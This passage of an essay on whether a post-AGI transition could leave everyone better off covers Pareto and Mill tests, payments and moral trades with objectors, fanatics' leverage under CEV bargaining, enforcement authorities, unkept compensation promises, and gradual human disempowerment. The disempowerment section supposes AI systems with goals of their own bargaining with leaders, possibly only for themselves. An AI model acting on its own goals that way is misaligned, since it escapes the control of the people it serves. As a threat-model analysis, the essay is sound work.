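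The broader exclusion has a drawback, because many people care more about their children than about themselves. Under this rule, if Luis's daughter joins and her life goes badly in a distant city, he is no worse off as long as he never finds out. Most parents would disagree. The rule makes more sense as an account of who should have a say over her life than of how well his life is going.

John Stuart Mill offered a different test, based on whether a change damages other people's interests. Green (2019) compares it with Pareto's in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*. A change passes Mill's test if it is a Pareto improvement within some group and doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside that group. Suppose seven billion people want to join and one billion stay behind with their interests intact. The change passes even if all one billion hate it.

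Green also proves that, under certain assumptions, the two tests permit the same changes. One assumption is that people don't object to a change that leaves their own interests intact and that everyone else accepts. That is reasonable for most economic questions, but Ruth objects to this kind of change, so the theorem doesn't show that the two tests agree in her case.

Mill's test also does not specify what counts as an interest. If the nine men in the village have an interest in praying together, the tenth man damages it by leaving, and the principle does not protect his choice. If they have no such interest, a whole village could empty without damaging anyone's interests. As Green points out, two people could accept Mill's principle and still disagree about particular cases.

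### Paying people who object

Joiners could pay objectors instead of ignoring them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal right. Suppose joining is worth $500,000 to Daniel, and one of his neighbours would stop objecting for $20,000. If the neighbour has a veto, Daniel can buy the neighbour's consent, and if Daniel has the right to join, the neighbour can't offer him enough to stay. Daniel joins either way, but we can be sure the neighbour is no worse off only if the neighbour has the veto.

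A veto would also encourage the neighbour to hold out for more, and people who had never minded might say they object in order to be paid. If everyone on Earth claimed $20,000, the total would be $160 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year.

Paying everyone the same amount would remove the reason to exaggerate objections. In an economy a thousand times larger than today's, $160 trillion would be about half a day's output, so these payments could satisfy everyone who would accept a modest sum to drop their objection.

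They wouldn't satisfy Ruth, who would regard the money as a bribe to tolerate something wrong. There is evidence that such offers can backfire. In 2007, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. People who regarded what they would be giving up as sacred became more hostile to a deal when it included money, but less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

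This suggests offering objectors something they value morally. In *Moral Trade*, Ord gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about global poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. She wouldn't have given that much for the poor alone, but getting Paul to give up meat roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

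Ruth might accept such a trade. Suppose she also hates factory farming, and the joiners offer to end it everywhere. If she thinks this does more good than their long lives do harm, she prefers the new world on balance, without compromising her convictions. The transition would then pass the Pareto test for Ruth with all her preferences counted, which none of the rules for ignoring her can achieve. The joiners would give up little if they can make meat cheaply without animals.

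*Counterfactual Trust* (2014) discusses what each side of such a deal has to believe about the other. Ruth must trust the joiners to keep their promise, and also trust that they wouldn't have ended factory farming anyway. If they were going to end it because the new meat was cheaper, she gets nothing in return for her consent. The joiners, in turn, worry that she exaggerated her horror of long lives to get more for the animals.

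People could also use such deals to make threats. Suppose a group announces that it will create a million suffering minds unless the joiners give it a galaxy. If the group would really do this, handing over the galaxy leaves everyone better off than refusing would, but it leaves the joiners worse off than if they had never dealt with the group. This second comparison is a sensible way to tell a threat from a trade, but it is hard to apply because the group can insist that it always wanted to create those minds. Giving in would also give other groups a reason to make similar threats.

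Some convictions rule out compensation, even in the form of moral concessions. If Ruth believes that one person living for 1,400 years is as bad as a billion people doing so, and worse than all the suffering on farms, the joiners have nothing to offer her.

### Bargaining with people who want others hurt

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that people like Ruth and Daniel would come to agree if AI helped them think. People today agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, even small differences in values may lead people to want very different things. A person who values pleasure above all may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which would look empty to someone who values achieving their goals.

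Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 because the US government demanded it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought therefore puts more hope in trade and compromise between people who still disagree, though only under the right conditions.

Compromise is easiest when the two sides want different things, as in the division of Earth and distant galaxies in *Stratified Utopia*. Ruth is harder to compromise with because she wants people everywhere to refrain from something, so giving her side the whole Earth wouldn't satisfy her.

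A bargain also needs a rule for what happens if it fails. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the wrong rule gives enormous power to people who want others hurt. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In the version Cederborg criticises, every person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain as if one vote drawn at random would decide everything if they failed to agree.

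Suppose there are 100 people, and one of them is a fanatic who wants the other 99 to suffer as much as possible.

| Outcome | Value to each of the 99 | Value to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| Good world with no punishment | 100 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment for the 99 | 0 | 10 |
| Maximum punishment for the 99 | −20,000 | 100 |
| One vote drawn at random | −101 | 1 |

A random draw gives the 99 a 99% chance of the good world and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment, so its average value to them is −101. They and the fanatic would all prefer the lesser punishment for certain, so all 100 delegates vote for it. If the maximum punishment were ten times worse, the 99 would accept anything better than −1,901, so the fanatic gains more power the more harm he wants to do. Someone who wanted only to ban dancing would have little leverage, because the others would have little to fear if she won the draw.

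Every delegate agrees to this result, which is a Pareto improvement on the random draw. Yudkowsky has since added a note that people with ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't try to implement CEV, even after long deliberation.

The fanatic's power depends on what happens without a deal. If everyone would then keep the life they would have had without AI, each of the 99 would veto any punishment that left them below that level. The fanatic could still block the good world, or demand most of the gains in return for his vote, but he couldn't make anyone worse off than the baseline. A Pareto test with a fixed baseline is therefore much safer than the parliament. But if several governments and companies are racing to build superintelligence, failure to agree may let whoever gets there first decide for everyone, which is uncomfortably close to a random draw.

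Cederborg extends his argument in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* to any AI that does what a group wants. A majority of 51 could use such an AI against the other 49. He thinks the underlying problem is that individuals have no special say over preferences that refer to them.

One reader proposed that no outcome should include people who don't consent to being there. Cederborg replied that this would rule out some bad outcomes, but wouldn't solve the problem of fanatics whose morality requires them to punish every heretic in existence. He instead proposes ignoring a preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person agrees to have it counted.

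This rule would exclude the fanatic's preference, but it might not exclude Ruth's. If she sincerely thinks Daniel would live and die better at 85, her preference expresses concern for his well-being, and it would count even though he disagrees. Missionaries could say the same about most of what they want for other people. The rule would have to require Daniel's approval in every case to protect him from people who mean well. For adults, that requirement comes close to premise 4.

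### What the claim becomes

People who accept premise 4 can still say that the transition leaves nobody worse off, but this means only that nobody has a complaint of the permitted kind, not that nobody objects. Deciding which kinds of complaint to permit is a moral judgement.

There is a good argument for disregarding preferences about how other people live, because joiners may have strong feelings about stayers too. When Maya dies at 85 of something a pill could have cured, people in Daniel's city might be more distressed than Ruth ever was by their long lives. If such preferences counted, a few billion joiners could use them to justify forcing the pill on the whole village. Ruth's way of life is safe only if other people's horror at it is disregarded, so she has a reason to accept a rule that also disregards hers.

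It may not persuade Ruth, who might expect her side to win or believe that stopping a great wrong matters more than keeping her own way of life. People who opposed slavery in other countries also cared about how strangers lived, and they were right. Someone who relies on premise 4 can answer that slavery had victims, whose own complaints were enough to condemn it, while a man who chooses to live for 1,400 years wrongs nobody. But Ruth believes that he does wrong somebody.

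## Who would enforce the arrangement, and whether it would last

Ruth and Daniel can live by different ideals only if someone stops her side from banning his long life and his side from forcing medicine on hers. Some hopeful accounts of AI describe futures that need little policing because everyone gains by cooperating. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a right to leave doesn't enforce itself in this way. A community may gain a lot by trapping its members. Premise 5 therefore depends on an enforcing authority, meaning whatever body upholds exit rights, non-interference and promised payments in every community.

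### How strong the authority would have to be

The authority couldn't let communities opt out of its rules, because the most abusive communities would opt out first. But an authority that nobody can leave is dangerous if it is also stronger than everyone else.

Suppose there are ten communities, each with a military strength of 10. An authority with a strength of 30 can stop any one of them from attacking another, and if it turns into a tyranny, the ten together can defeat it. Suppose one community then uses AI to reach a strength of 1,000. To restrain it, the authority needs more than that, say 1,050. The other nine have 90 between them, so they can't defeat the authority unless the strongest community helps them. Stayers would be safe only as long as the authority and the strongest community didn't make a deal at their expense.

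In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe two ways the state could fail if AI matches people at most tasks. It could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control everyone, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its standing because private groups with their own AI have outgrown it.

Liberals usually answer that states already provide this kind of enforcement. People in France can escape the police only by moving to a country with its own police, but few call that tyranny, because elections, courts and a division of powers limit what the police may do. Goldstein and Salib think the same tools could stop any one body from dominating the future. They note that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and doubt that people in liberal societies would agree to create one. If they are right, a world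 tyranny is less likely, but it is also less clear who would restrain a community stronger than every government.

Constitutional limits also depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse a president's illegal orders. A president who expects refusals may not give such an order. An authority with AI police would need far fewer people to cooperate. Developers could build AI police that refuse illegal orders too, but everyone would then have to trust whoever builds and updates them.

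### A promise that falls due too late

Even an authority that starts with good intentions may have little reason to keep paying compensation. Owners of AI would promise the money while workers can still strike, vote and fight, but would have to pay it when they may no longer need workers.

Suppose workers now receive 60 a year and owners 40. If the workers cooperate now, AI will later raise total income to 400, of which the owners promise the workers 120. But by then a strike would cost the owners only 10, so they would pay no more than 10 to avoid one.

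| | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|
| Workers refuse to cooperate | 60 | 40 |
| Workers cooperate and owners keep the promise | 120 | 280 |
| Workers cooperate and owners break the promise | 10 | 390 |

Workers who see this coming will refuse, and both sides will miss an outcome they would prefer. The owners would therefore gain if they could make their promise impossible to break. Refusing works only if the workers can act together and stop the technology. If a rival country would build it anyway and leave the workers with 30, they might have to accept a much less reliable promise.

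*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses similar reasoning to explain why the rich gave votes to people who would tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. In the paper's model, the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain moments. The rich could offer payments to prevent one, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes.

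Suppose the poor can get 10 from the rich in any year when they can threaten revolution, and a revolution would give them 4 every year, net of the destruction. If they can threaten one every other year, payments average 5 a year and they have no reason to revolt. If the chance comes only once in ten years, payments average 1, so they would revolt while they can. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they prevent it by giving the poor the vote, which lets them tax the rich every year. A rare threat therefore leads to lasting rights, because the poor can't count on frequent threats to keep ordinary payments going. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state rather than extending the vote.

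They later corrected their main proposition, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, but economists still use the point about promises. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), for example, calls the welfare state "a commitment technology". It also compares redistribution to a dial that "does not hold its setting by itself", because people have to keep defending redistribution politically.

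If AI ends people's ability to strike or revolt, Acemoglu and Robinson's account implies that a promise of future payments would be worth almost nothing, because people would have little means of enforcing it. It also implies that workers should demand lasting rights while they still have leverage. But Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away again. In a footnote, they accept that coups happen but argue that it is difficult to exclude people who already have votes and parties. Much of that difficulty comes from strikes, unrest and soldiers who won't cooperate, and AI could reduce all three.

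Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped to spread the vote, especially to women. Their model explains women's suffrage least well, because women won the vote without being able to threaten a revolution. This offers some comfort, since it shows that people with little power to hurt anyone can sometimes gain rights and keep them.

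### Ways to make the promise binding

Owners could hand over shares of the capital before workers lose their leverage. In the two-period game, suppose they give workers shares that will pay 120 a year. If workers care only about their average income, and would get 10 if they lost the shares, they should accept if they think they have at least a 45% chance of keeping them. If a rival country would build the technology anyway, an 18% chance would be enough. Workers might therefore accept a deal that is still a bad gamble compared with a future without transformative AI. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* warns that waiting until labour markets collapse would weaken workers' position further.

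Even people who own capital may not keep their influence for long. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. They lost that position, often peacefully, because the new fortunes came from factories and railways that other people founded. Ordinary shareholders could lose influence in the same way, since they can't easily buy into every new company.

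Suppose that each time the economy doubles, newcomers take a tenth of the gains that would have gone to the original shareholders. The original shareholders' fraction of the economy then falls to 95% of what it was before the doubling. After ten doublings they own 60% of an economy about 1,000 times larger, so they are about 600 times richer. After 45 doublings they own less than 10%. They would still be extremely rich, as long as whoever owned the rest respected their property.

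The weakness of shares as a remedy is that the government that enforces these legal claims can also tax them away or cancel them. Trammell and Ho's most extreme scheme addresses this directly by giving everyone a switch that can turn off some machines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also favours giving people leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labour. The switches work only if nobody can build machines without them, so they too depend on inspections by someone people can trust.

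Constitutional rights are harder to repeal than ordinary laws, but they protect people only while courts and officials uphold them. Honduras gave investors a 50-year guarantee, but its Congress still repealed the law it was based on.

A newer idea is to build AI systems that carry out an agreement whatever either side later wants. The joiners' city might give such a system control of a fund that pays Maya's village every year. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says the ability to make binding commitments could solve many problems of trust but also makes threats more believable. Ransomware, for instance, works better when victims are sure paying will get their data back. People might also race to commit first, and two parties with incompatible commitments could end up in a conflict that neither can call off.

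Goldstein and Salib don't see why people would prefer AI-backed deals to contracts, elections and laws. Stayers would have a reason, because all of those depend on institutions that joiners might outgrow. But nobody could correct an unbreakable commitment, so if the village settled for too little or wrote the terms badly, its great-grandchildren would have to live with the mistake. Letting both sides agree to change the payments within fixed limits seems safer than making the arrangement completely rigid.

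### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. People influence institutions deliberately as voters and consumers, but institutions also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on their own families. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen it disappear.

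*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* traces much of this leverage to industrialisation, which brought workers together in cities where they could organise strikes. Governments also came to depend on mass taxation and mass armies. AI could weaken each of these sources of leverage, and it could also make surveillance cheap. According to an index the post cites, at least 75 of 176 countries already had AI surveillance in 2019.

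Competition would push companies and governments to replace people with AI systems. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officers may fear neighbours that don't. Each decision could look sensible by itself. In the milder outcome, people stay rich and keep voting while AI systems make nearly all the decisions that matter. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

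Compensation could even speed this up. When a government depends on taxing its citizens, it needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it instead taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens need the government far more than it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can often ignore their citizens because their money comes from elsewhere.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison fails because the theory of oil states applies to money from abroad that only a few people help to collect. If citizens own the AI systems, the government still depends on citizens for revenue, and they could refuse to pay. If one company owns all the AI, voters have an obvious reason to elect someone who will tax or seize it. If redistribution gave people large enough incomes, they would also remain the economy's main customers, so companies would keep making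 what people want.

Human work might keep its value if AI systems have more valuable work than they can do, because employers may then pay people well to do the rest. This stops being true if people and AI systems compete for the same scarce energy and land, because an employer might then get more from the energy by running another AI system.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes companies run by AI, similarly suggests that governments could reduce inequality by taxing those companies. It leaves other kinds of disempowerment for politics to address.

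These replies work well as long as votes decide what governments do, but Kulveit and colleagues ask why governments would keep obeying votes once they no longer need the voters. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology may give ordinary citizens dangerous weapons, so leaders might have more to fear from them than they do today. They add that AI systems with goals of their own might bargain with leaders and demand redistribution. A stayer might not want to rely on either possibility, because a government that fears homemade biological weapons has a reason to watch everyone closely, and AI systems might demand redistribution only for themselves.

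In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they feared. The feedback loops in these accounts all make things worse. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but opposition helps only if it comes while governments still need people's cooperation, so stayers have another reason to settle terms early.

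The worse version of disempowerment rules out a Pareto improvement. The milder version is harder to judge. It may make people who care about health and comfort much better off, but anyone who values having a say in how their country is run loses something that no income can replace.

### When the authority may enter a community

An authority strong enough to protect communities must also decide when to intervene on behalf of the people inside them. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, starts from a rule of non-interference between communities, like the one states have long claimed for themselves. The rule would protect a community only if it met a few minimum standards, the most important being that members are free to leave. If a community used the rule to trap its members, the authority could respond with targeted, non-violent measures.

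He also gives an example in which outsiders were right to interfere, the British East India Company's ban on burning widows in India. But the Company was a conqueror that ruled for profit, and the power that let it stop the burnings also let it exploit the people it governed. A body that intervenes for good reason can therefore still be dangerous.

The right to leave suggests that the authority should usually not interfere with adults who know about the alternatives and can go, however unpleasant it finds their customs. It has a much stronger case for intervening when the victims can't leave and the harm is severe, as when parents beat a child. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that people already argue over where to draw this line in religious education and family life. Drawing it would be harder if the officials came from a far more capable society and saw the ordinary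 way villages raise children as neglect.

Digital minds would need protection most. A woman whose community abuses her might reach an embassy, but a digital mind could not if it existed only on a computer in someone's cellar. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, it would experience a week's wait for a search warrant as 19 years. Its owner might also have designed it to want whatever happens to it. Ramsahoye worries that states could create whole populations designed to have no wish to leave. The authority would learn very little by asking such minds whether they consent, so it would need rules about which minds people may create.

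To enforce those rules, the authority would have to inspect computers inside communities that had done nothing suspicious. That is a large exception to non-interference, and officials could use it as a pretext for spying. If only very large computers could run such minds, the authority could inspect those and leave Maya's village alone. If small computers could run them too, the authority would have to choose between searching homes and letting some abuse go undetected. The choice is worse because nobody knows which systems can suffer.

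### Slow erosion through competition and persuasion

A community can also disappear without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose the joiners persuade 1% of the remaining stayers to join each year, and births only replace deaths. Half the stayers would have left after 69 years, and nine-tenths after 229. Those who were glad to leave would have no complaint, but the last stayers might be too few to live as they want.

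Ramsahoye sorts the possible results by how well communities pass on their culture and how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Communities keep their culture | Many sealed societies, some of them prisons | Many distinct societies with free movement between them |
| Communities lose their culture | Stagnation everywhere, with nothing new coming in | One culture spreads everywhere |

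He hopes for a future where people can move freely and cultures still survive. But one culture might take over because its ideas spread best, because a country with the most powerful AI imposes them, or because everyone comes to share the same idea of utopia. Aaron Aggarwal explains in a subsection why this is hard to avoid. Closing the borders protects a culture from outside influence but traps its members and silences dissent, while reopening them exposes the culture to takeover again. The good outcome depends on whether communities can block some influences and let others in.

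A village that blocked manipulative software but let visitors speak would need someone to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. A resident who hears that she could live for 1,400 years may change her mind about staying because the argument is good or because the city's AI targeted her particular fears.

Ramsahoye thinks the system might have to exclude or even eliminate cultures that try to convert everyone if attack turns out to be easier than defence in this contest of ideas. That would conflict with the tolerance the plan is based on, and it would violate non-interference far more seriously than most preaching does. The authority should therefore act against force and deception but leave preaching alone.

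Persuasion could also weaken the voter support that protects compensation. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models leaders who need majority support and can pay to change what people want. As AI makes this cheaper, a single group of leaders has reason to keep the public closely divided, so that shifting the majority later costs less. If 80 voters in 100 support payments to stayers, opponents have to change 31 minds to win a majority. If 51 support them, opponents have to change only two. When two groups compete, the results are less certain, and competition can sometimes make the public less divided. A payment that needs a new majority every year would be much more vulnerable to this than one that a small shift in opinion couldn't end.

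### The scramble before a settlement

All these arrangements depend on an agreement already being in place. Until there is one, AI will be advancing while nobody has settled who owns what, and each party may try to improve its position. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a "last scramble" and suggests that it may be the most dangerous phase.

The promise of a lasting settlement could worsen the scramble for resources beforehand. Suppose everyone expects an agreement to fix each party's share of resources at whatever it then holds, and the economy to grow a thousandfold afterward. An extra 1% of today's resources would become ten times today's entire economy, so a government that values each additional unit of resources equally would take large risks to get it.

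On Drexler's logarithmic measure, a party that moves from 50% to 51% of resources gains only 0.02, compared with 6.9 from the growth. But a party that moves from 0.1% to 1.1% gains 2.4. So even if everyone values resources as Drexler supposes, those who expect to be left with almost nothing still have a strong reason to fight. Guaranteeing them a decent share early would remove much of that reason, and the others would lose little on the same measure.

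Fear can start a scramble too. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail, and so make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect AI to reach a decisive threshold, whether or not it ever does. A government that believes its rival is about to seize everything may strike first, even if the rival has no such plan.

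Drexler thinks AI could reduce this fear by letting states design and build defensive systems quickly and in large numbers, so that they might protect themselves without threatening anyone else. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, this requires that defending what you have takes fewer resources than taking what others have.

Suppose everything in Maya's village is worth 100, and an attacker must spend 3 for every 1 that the village spends on defence. If the village spends 34, an attack costs 102 and isn't worth making, however rich the attacker is. If attackers had to spend only 1 for every 1 the village spends, the village would need to spend more than the 100 it has to deter them.

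But the same land might be worth 10,000 to a company that wants to build data centres on it. Even with the threefold advantage, the village would need to spend more than 3,333 to defend it. It could survive only with help from allies or from the authority, so better defences would reduce its need for protection but not remove it. The defences would also have to arrive before the new weapons, because the village might already be lost if they came a year late.

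Secure defence would also make it harder to rescue anyone, because the same defences that protect a village of stayers from the joiners' army could let a community that tortures digital minds keep out the authority. The authority might therefore insist on a way through every community's defences, and the villagers would have to trust that nobody else could ever use it.
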